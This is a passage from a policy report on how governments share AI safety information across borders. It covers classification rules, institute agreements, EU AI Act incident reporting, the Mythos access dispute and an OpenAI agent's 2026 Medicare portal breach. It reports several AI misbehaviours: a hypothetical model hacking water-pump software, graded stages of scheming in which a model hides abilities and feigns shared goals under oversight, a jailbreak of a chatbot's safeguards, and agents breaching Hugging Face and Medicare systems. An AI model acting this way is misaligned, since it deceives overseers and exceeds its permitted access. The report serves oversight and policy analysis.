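For less sensitive material, generally classified no higher than EU Restricted, the Council's secretary-general can make an administrative arrangement with another country instead of a full agreement. This might suit regulators better because their staff without security clearance could read the information, but the arrangement covers only the Council's own secretariat. The European Commission, which houses the EU's AI Office, has separate rules and has committed to equivalent standards.

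### How a safety warning can get stuck

Suppose that an AI developer tells a US civilian regulator about a test in which its model broke into the software that controls water pumps. The model used a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Utilities in another country run the same software. The US regulator wants to warn the water regulator there, whose staff have no security clearance. The warning could stop at any of five points:

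1. The US regulator's staff believe that the report needs classification but have no authority to classify it. They must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency that has the authority, which then has 30 days to decide.
2. That agency classifies the report as Secret. Staff at the US regulator who have clearance can challenge the decision, but the foreign regulator cannot, because only people authorised to hold the information may bring a challenge.
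3. An intelligence agency adds a paragraph explaining that a hostile group knows about the flaw. The US regulator needs that agency's consent to send the paragraph abroad, unless it has some other authority to do so.
4. The other country has no security agreement with the United States. US officials must ensure that recipients outside the executive branch protect classified information to an equivalent standard, and without an agreement they may have no accepted way to check.
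5. The report reaches the other country's government, but the water regulator's staff cannot read it. If a cleared official reads it for them, that official still cannot give the details to the utilities without permission.

### What each remedy loses

An unclassified summary may be the quickest way past all five points. The US order directs officials, whenever practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum or to prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. The summary could name the pump software and advise utilities to disconnect it from the internet, without explaining how the attack works or who knows about it.

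The foreign regulator then could not test its own systems for the flaw. It would also find it harder to judge the urgency without the paragraph about the hostile group. These gaps matter less if the regulator can demand records from the software's maker, much as the FDA did with drug companies after the poisonings abroad. But naming the software could help an attacker, so the classifying agency might insist on a vaguer warning.

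Declassifying the report would let the US regulator send all of it under ordinary confidentiality rules, which still protect trade secrets. The official who classified the report, or that official's successor or supervisor, can usually declassify it. An official can also choose an event that will end the classification automatically, such as the release of a fix for the flaw.

But by then the most dangerous period might have passed. Declassification is also hard to reverse once the information is public. An agency head would have to approve reclassification personally, and could do so only if officials could reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

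The foreign regulator could instead obtain clearance for a few liaison staff, if the two governments had an agreement. These staff could read the full report and judge how serious it was, but they could not discuss it with uncleared colleagues, who would probably include most of the inspectors. Under the EU rules, anything at EU Confidential or above also requires secured areas and approved computer systems, which a small regulator might rarely use.

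A transfer between intelligence services avoids most of these problems, because the services already have cleared staff and secure channels. The closest partners, such as the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), could probably send the report quickly. But an intelligence service normally has no power to make a water utility replace its software. The regulator that has this power might never learn of the report, or might be unable to cite it if a utility challenged its order in court.

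The US order also allows an agency head, in an emergency, to disclose classified information to people who are not eligible to see it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The text does not limit recipients to Americans, so it might cover a foreign regulator during an attack on a water supply. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. A flaw that nobody had yet exploited might not count as an imminent threat.

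The developer might also be able to report the flaw abroad itself. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private company's own test results could remain outside the order even after the government classified the report based on them. A government contractor would have less freedom, and other laws, such as export controls, might still apply. The foreign regulator would also not receive anything that US agencies had added.

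### Why governments keep these controls

An attacker could learn how to exploit an unfixed flaw from a detailed account of it, and utilities in both countries would remain exposed until they installed a fix from the software's maker. The hostile group might also use the intelligence agency's paragraph to work out who had informed on them.

President Trump said in 2026 that one official, Pulte, could declassify whatever he wanted. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed.

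A partner's weak security can also undo the sender's precautions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised the possibility that an adversary could get information from an ally that it could not get from US systems (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The theft of tax data in Bulgaria exposed other countries' records in this way.

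Originator control also encourages governments to share, because a government that discloses a source's information needs to trust that its partner will not pass it on.

### The evidence of over-classification

These reasons justify classifying some records, but US officials acknowledge that agencies classify too many. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that outdated procedures led to "incorrect classifications" and trapped important data in separate parts of the department. Lawrence also reported that an earlier Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent over-classification by officials using old software. The notice put the Defense Department's paper backlog at about 140 million pages.

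Wallin said over-classified information may not reach organisations that need it, including allies in a military coalition. He thought the vast majority of information was not sensitive enough for misclassifying it to be worrying.

The memo and the notice both argued for new technology, so their writers had a reason to stress the old system's failings. But the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy, made a similar complaint nearly three decades ago. It found a deeply rooted culture of secrecy and urged Congress to set classification rules in law. Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Air Force was still describing the same problem 16 years later.

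Nobody knows how much information the US government wrongly classifies. The office that oversees classification has not published government-wide totals of classification decisions since the 2017 figures because the agencies' data were too poor. Even those totals did not show how many decisions were wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for greater openness, attributes much of the overclassification to subjective standards. For example, the State Department may approve a document for declassification, but the CIA may then insist that it stay secret.

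The same institute reports that the US National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' files, so it sends them back to the agency that produced them, which may refer parts of them to several other agencies. Some releases have stalled for decades. A safety warning would presumably move faster than these historical records, but a report containing material from three agencies could still need a separate decision from each before it went abroad.

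Officials also over-mark information that falls below the classified levels. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CBS News that when he was a government contractor, the general guidance was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI" (controlled unclassified information). For classified information, the US order requires officials to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

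The Pentagon hopes that AI will reduce these errors. Feinberg's memo ordered a small trial of the Air Force's automated classification tools within six months, and by late November the department was rolling out a new system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Wallin saw potential benefits but warned that the tools could also make mistakes faster. If the tools speed up declassification, an adversary may have more harmless pieces of information to combine to work out a secret.

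## What the AI institutes have agreed to share

Classification and dependence on developers both limit what a government's AI testers can send abroad. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, mostly work by agreement with developers and do not regulate them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers.

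Developers get free testing in return. According to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute's staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. They report such flaws to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the institute what it has done.

Institutes have therefore promised to keep much of what they know secret. In 2024 Pistillo and Stix thought that the UK institute most likely marked material from developers as Official, with the labels "Sensitive" and "Commercial" added. They argued that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it both studies models and enforces the law. Pistillo and Stix suggested separating its testing staff from its enforcement staff, or protecting companies that disclose problems in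 good faith.

### The UK–US memorandum of 2024

The UK and the United States signed the first of the institutes' agreements on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and "contracts". An institute's contract with a developer can therefore stop the institute from sharing information that the law would allow it to share.

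The institutes also intended to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The summary describes intentions rather than legal duties, and it sets out no confidentiality rules, purpose limitation or procedure for suspending the exchange. The FDA's commitments with European medicine regulators are not legally binding either, but they specify who may see a record and what happens if a court asks for it.

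The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its US counterpart under the memorandum, according to Pistillo and Stix. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also cites a joint research and testing exercise by the two institutes as an example of collaboration.

### The international network

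In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A network of institutes followed later that year. At its first meeting, the participants committed to share research findings, domestic test results, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, 2025), which leaves every member free to share nothing.

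The network has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not listed as members, and Kenya joined without signing it.

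Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to show each other testing tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They also completed their first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods help institutes interpret each other's results, but a member can adopt them without disclosing anything about a particular model.

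### The UK's agreements with Australia and Canada

The UK has also made agreements with individual members of the network. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia. The two institutes will share information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, testing practices and research findings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges.

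The partnership with Canada began as a statement of intent, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). It dealt more with staff and computing than with sensitive records. The two countries planned to second staff to each other and share computing resources, and the UK institute offered the Canadian institute part of its priority access to a national computing facility for their joint research. They left further details to a later memorandum.

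The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. They promised regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, emerging risks and testing methods, and agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The main addition, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), is better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The announcement does not define "sensitive reporting" or specify the partnership's confidentiality terms or legal status.

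Five Eyes intelligence channels could carry classified material that an ordinary exchange between institutes could not. But they would leave out six of the network's ten members: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If the UK and Canada treat AI incident reports as sensitive reporting, their own regulators may not see the reports either.

### No agreement uses pairwise activation

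Each bilateral agreement had to be negotiated separately. The network has a common membership, but its members do not list partners and have not promised to exchange anything in particular. Under the tax framework, by contrast, two authorities activate an exchange by listing each other.

Ten members can form 45 pairs. The UK has agreements with at least four of its nine possible partners, including one with Singapore that Pistillo and Stix mention. The agreements show which partners the UK has chosen, but those partners have no standard terms to rely on. An institute deciding whether to send a test result to the UK, Canada or Australia would have to ask about that country's safeguards, whereas a tax authority can look up its partner's.

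### Three categories of information

Thurnherr proposed a way for the UK and US institutes to decide what to give the network. When information seems useful to share, an institute would ask whether it is potentially sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it keeps the information out of the network for now but may give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. Applying these questions gave the following results:

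| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed testing methods, test results shared after a model's release |
| Share only with highly trusted partners | Reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, test results shared before a model's release, access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as model weights |

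Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Sharing a testing method is risky in a less obvious way. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to find prompts or tools that draw out the ability, and a full account of the test could show an attacker how to do the same. Leaked results could also lead a competitor to pursue research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

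The other danger is that developers stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask them for. The UK and US institutes would lose the most because the leading developers are in their countries.

Thurnherr still thought that both institutes would gain from sharing the safer material. Common standards would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Institutes with few staff could avoid repeating each other's work, although some repetition is useful because it can expose a faulty method.

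Under the proposal, institutes could agree openly on what counts as an AI incident, but they would share detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers only with close allies. Those reports might reveal weaknesses that a thief could use to steal a model. Less detailed versions might go to more countries. The table does not cover other incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and reports of those may contain fewer secrets.

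These categories are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested them against actual leaks. Thurnherr acknowledged that they are broad and would need frequent revision, particularly if institutes gained the power to demand information and so had less reason to protect developers' goodwill. The published agreements nevertheless follow a similar order. The whole network discusses methods, while the UK and Canada reserve a separate channel for sensitive reporting.

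### The proposal for graded warnings

In December 2024, Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research proposed sorting information by how close a model was to a dangerous capability. Developers would break each such capability into the simpler abilities it requires and arrange these in zones of increasing danger.

Their example was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the lowest zone, a model can reason about itself and the existence of oversight. Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Close to the most dangerous zone, it can deliberately hide its abilities during tests or pretend to share its developers' goals. In the final stages, it can do this even under strong oversight.

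A developer would tell an institute when it first detected one of these abilities, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the report more strictly in each successive zone, classifying it if necessary, and would alert other institutes that could keep it secure. At the time, developers often disclosed capabilities only when they released a model, which left governments little time to prepare.

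Pistillo and Stix borrowed two devices from intelligence agencies for sharing the warnings between countries. One is a marking that lists the countries allowed to receive a document, which they thought governments could adapt for cleared staff at AI institutes. The other is the tearline, a part of a secret report that gives the substance without revealing sources or methods. An institute could use a tearline to warn that a model had reached a certain zone while leaving out the test that proved it. With the marking, as with a tax authority's partner list, the sender chooses who receives information, but it chooses for each document instead of for a whole relationship.

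None of the agreements described above adopts these zones. The UK's 2026 agreements with Australia and Canada cover new capabilities and emerging risks, but the governments have not announced which capabilities would require a warning or how quickly they must give one. The scheme also needed developers to agree on the zones and voluntarily report bad news about unreleased models. In 2026 a developer did announce a dangerous capability before general release, but a dispute over access to the model followed.

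### European access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. Under an initiative named Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

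The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, The Indian Express reported. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. The EU's AI Office belongs to the same network of institutes, but the Commission had no access to the model and could not check those findings itself.

European officials objected on grounds of security and independence. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) states that in May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic had to be transparent and give the Commission assurances about the risks. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Thirty members from six political groups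 asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could fall into the wrong hands. In June, it extended access to 150 more companies in 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The White House also opposed wider access.

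Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the company might want only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. He thought the UK institute had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Fear of regulation may also have played a part but cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in the same month.

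Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides still had to settle the terms. They had not yet agreed what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems when ENISA used the model on them, diena.lt reported. An agency that tests its defences with a company's model may have to reveal weaknesses in those defences to the company.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide because it could not reliably separate users by nationality, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The government suspected that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic disputed this. Regnier replied that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

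Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). Two days after that report, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that access would partially reopen, starting with Americans. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had still not produced "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

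ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the original announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. By then the Commission had gained new enforcement powers, but it has not said whether these powers or the political pressure changed Anthropic's position.

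In the meantime, European banks and governments could not test their defences against Mythos, while the largest American banks could. How much harm this did is uncertain. By June, CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reported that early fears about the model appeared overstated, but the Commission had to rely on others for that judgement too.

An opt-in agreement between institutes could have let the UK institute send unpublished test results to the AI Office, if its arrangement with Anthropic allowed this. Access to the model itself would still have depended on Anthropic, which controlled the model, and on the US government, which could block access.

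Even the institute with the best access could not count on receiving newer versions of a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA's access did not extend to the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the UK institute had not received that version either.

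## What the EU AI Act lets authorities pass to other countries

The EU's AI Office can demand information from AI developers, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute depends on their goodwill. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the 2024 EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, so the office holds records that regulators abroad may want. The Act also contains an information gateway for sending such records outside the EU, much as the Enterprise Act does for the UK's competition authority.

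### The duty of confidentiality and the gateway

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets and other business information, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, classified information, and the effective enforcement of the Act itself. The confidentiality rules applied before most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

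Article 78(3) adds limits for AI systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. An authority that received information about such a system in confidence must consult the authority that supplied it and the body using the system before disclosing it, if disclosure would endanger public or national security. This is weaker than originator control, because the supplying authority can object but has no veto. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data. When police or immigration authorities develop a system, its technical documentation stays on their premises. According to the text on Springlex, only inspectors with the appropriate security clearance may read it.

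The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* sets out paragraph 5, which lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU "where necessary". They must respect any relevant international or trade agreement and must have concluded a bilateral or multilateral arrangement with the regulator "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

Paragraph 5 does not require the company's consent, unlike the EU's competition treaty with the UK. It also does not oblige the EU to send anything. Because it applies to "regulatory authorities", an AI institute without regulatory powers, such as the UK's, might not qualify as a recipient.

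Because paragraph 5 covers multilateral arrangements, it allows for a framework agreement. The Commission and the 27 member states are 28 possible senders, so separate arrangements with ten foreign regulators could require 280 texts. One common text with lists of partners could replace them. Paragraph 5 does not require anyone to publish the arrangements, so developers have no equivalent of the OECD's public list of active tax relationships.

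Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It's unclear whether this covers confidential information sent outside the EU, since the phrase could refer only to cooperation between member states. A warning with no confidential details would be safer to send.

### Incident reports on general-purpose models

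Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and describe possible corrective measures. The requirement applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It took effect in August 2025, a year before the office could enforce it (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets more precise deadlines, which are listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. High-risk AI systems are the other main group whose incidents companies must report, and the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the binding deadlines for them.

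| Type of incident | General-purpose models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
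| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a report covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

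The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Lawyers at act legal would have expected the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A foreign regulator would need to know this too, or it might treat a company's first guess about the cause as a settled finding.

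In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act was not entirely clear about how serious an incident had to be before a company must report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that companies may not have to report some future incidents at all. Any incidents that companies don't report to the Commission would also be missing from what it shares with foreign regulators.

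### Incident reports on high-risk systems

High-risk systems include AI used in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 73, the company that provides the system reports an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products) in the country where it occurred. That authority must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission should therefore learn of every reported incident, which makes it the obvious body to deal with foreign regulators.

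The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted on 8 July, changes this route for some systems. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority where the company or its representative is based. Sharing with countries outside the EU remains optional.

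The Omnibus also delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, but reports under it probably won't begin until those dates because no system will count as high-risk before then.

Even then, many older systems will fall outside the Act. It will cover a system already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could keep selling copies of an unchanged model without having to report incidents. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

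For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The device laws still cover injuries, so a European authority could already report a dangerous AI device through the device regulators' exchange.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft, the Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so reports about those models have separate guidance and templates.

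### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and conduct its own evaluations of models under Article 92. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

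When inspecting the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. It can't do this outside the EU, and many of the largest developers are American, so the office has its own reason to want help from regulators abroad.

Yet the evidence the office gathers may be harder to share than the incident report that prompted the inquiry. Under Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, information that the office collects with its powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". On a strict reading, a foreign regulator could not use that information to enforce its own country's law. The restriction does not cover incident reports, because companies file those under other articles.

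The AI Office could also hold back reports related to an open investigation until it ends, because Article 78 protects investigations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the national security exclusion removes

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so both a private contractor's system and an army's can qualify. Member states also keep their own powers over national security.

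Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition system to a police force and to an intelligence agency that uses it only for national security. A fault leads the police to arrest the wrong person. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company may have to report this as a breach of fundamental rights. If the same fault misleads the intelligence agency, the Act does not require a report. A foreign regulator therefore could not conclude that the system was working well because there were no reports.

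The Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models, so a developer that sells a model to the general public in the EU still has reporting duties if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those duties cover a failure inside the army's own system. Even if they do, the government might classify the details before the AI Office sees them.

### Transfers of personal data

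Some reports will identify a victim, an employee or a suspected attacker. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the EU's data protection laws in force. National authorities follow the General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission follows Regulation 2018/1725, which has similar rules for EU institutions. Both laws offer three main ways to send personal data to a regulator outside the EU:

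- The Commission has decided that the country protects personal data adequately. Such a decision may not cover regulators. The one for Canada, for example, covers commercial organisations.
- The two authorities have agreed safeguards, either in a binding instrument or in an administrative arrangement that gives people enforceable rights. The second kind needs approval from a data protection authority.
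- An exception applies, for instance because the transfer is necessary for important reasons of public interest. This suits an emergency better than a regular exchange.

These conditions are separate from Article 78, so a country might protect personal data well but have no confidentiality arrangement for AI, or the reverse. Often the simplest solution is to remove anything that identifies a person, as medical device regulators do with patient data, but that works less well when a foreign regulator needs the name of a suspected attacker.

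### One report from a developer to a foreign regulator

Suppose an American developer offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU and has signed the Code. On 1 March it learns that intruders have copied the model's weights. The copy is on servers in a country outside the EU, and that country's AI regulator has not heard about the theft.

The developer first has to decide whether the theft is a serious incident under the Act. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone may fall outside it. Under the Code, however, the theft of weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer, as a signatory, reports it to the AI Office by 6 March. A company that had not signed the Code might wait to report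 it.

The office must keep the report confidential under Article 78. It can demand more detail about the developer's security under Article 91 if the information is necessary to check compliance with the Act.

To send the report abroad, the office has to show that the exchange is necessary. This should be easy here, because only the foreign authorities can order the owner of the servers to preserve evidence or shut the servers down. But the office may not be able to justify sending the whole report. The foreign regulator needs to know where the copy is and how to recognise it, but probably doesn't need a full description of the developer's defences.

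Next, the office checks that it has an arrangement with the regulator, that the arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality, and that no trade agreement prohibits the exchange. Without an arrangement, the office cannot use paragraph 5. It could instead ask the developer to contact the regulator directly, or it could send a general warning that reveals no confidential information.

The report also names two engineers whose accounts the intruders used. The office can either delete everything that identifies them or use one of the three data protection grounds to send their names.

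Finally, suppose a member state's intelligence service has added a classified paragraph about the intruders. The office would need that state's consent to release it, and the foreign country would normally need a security of information agreement with the EU. If either is missing, the office can leave out the paragraph and send the rest. The regulator would then know where the stolen model was but might not know who had taken it.

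### Is "adequate" confidentiality workable?

Paragraph 5 does not define "adequate", which leaves authorities some freedom. The UK's competition gateway requires protection "substantially similar" to the UK's own, which sounds stricter. Paragraph 5 also does not require the confidentiality arrangement itself to be a treaty, so a detailed arrangement between regulators might be enough. EMA and FDA exchange trade secrets under commitments that are not legally binding between them.

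The purpose of the Act's secrecy rules also supports reading them to allow sharing with foreign regulators. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) discusses "qualified transparency", which gives oversight bodies access that the general public does not have. A foreign regulator with a strict duty of secrecy could be treated as one of these bodies.

On the other hand, "guaranteeing" is a strong word, and a regulator may be unable to guarantee secrecy if its courts or its freedom of information law can override its promises. "Adequate" may also be stricter than it sounds. In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an "adequate" level of data protection had to be essentially equivalent to the EU's. The court might not apply the same standard here, because that case rested on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, but a cautious official would have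 to consider that it might.

Companies could exploit this uncertainty. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that asserting a trade secret was often enough to obstruct access or delay enforcement under the Act, because the Act had no mechanism for resolving such disputes. The Commission can now fine developers, which it could not do then, so the argument is weaker when applied to what the AI Office can obtain. It is still relevant to sharing with other countries, because an official who sends a secret to the wrong country cannot get it back.

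The Commission has little experience of sharing this material freely, even internally. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or vice versa.

The condition looks workable for a regulator with firm secrecy laws and a limited purpose for the information. It is more likely to slow the first few arrangements than to prevent them. Checking would take a lot of work if all 28 possible senders did it separately, but they could share it, as tax authorities do through the Global Forum.

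An EU arrangement would need its own limits on how recipients use safety reports and pass them on. Keeping the reports secret from the public would not be enough, because US agencies can usually share a foreign government's confidential reports with one another. Without those limits, a report could reach a security agency that the AI Office never chose as a partner.

Developers could make some exchanges unnecessary by filing the same report in several countries. Christoph argues that common formats would make this cheaper than preparing a separate package for each regulator, and would let Japanese or Australian officials interpret a document written for the EU. But a company has to file abroad only if the other country has its own reporting law. Regulators in countries without one would still depend on the company's goodwill or on Article 78.

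## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and plans to share incident reports

Australia was one of the countries that depended on developers' goodwill. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The prime minister's office heard about it three months later.

### How the news reached Canberra

In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It entered the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

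| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 |

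The company therefore accounts for 83 of the roughly 92 days. For most of that time it did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach during a review of past agent activity, which it started after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then waited at least four more weeks, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

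The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* on the news aggregator HeadTopics, but the government did not receive formal notice then.

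The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected mainly to the delay and the use of a public inbox.

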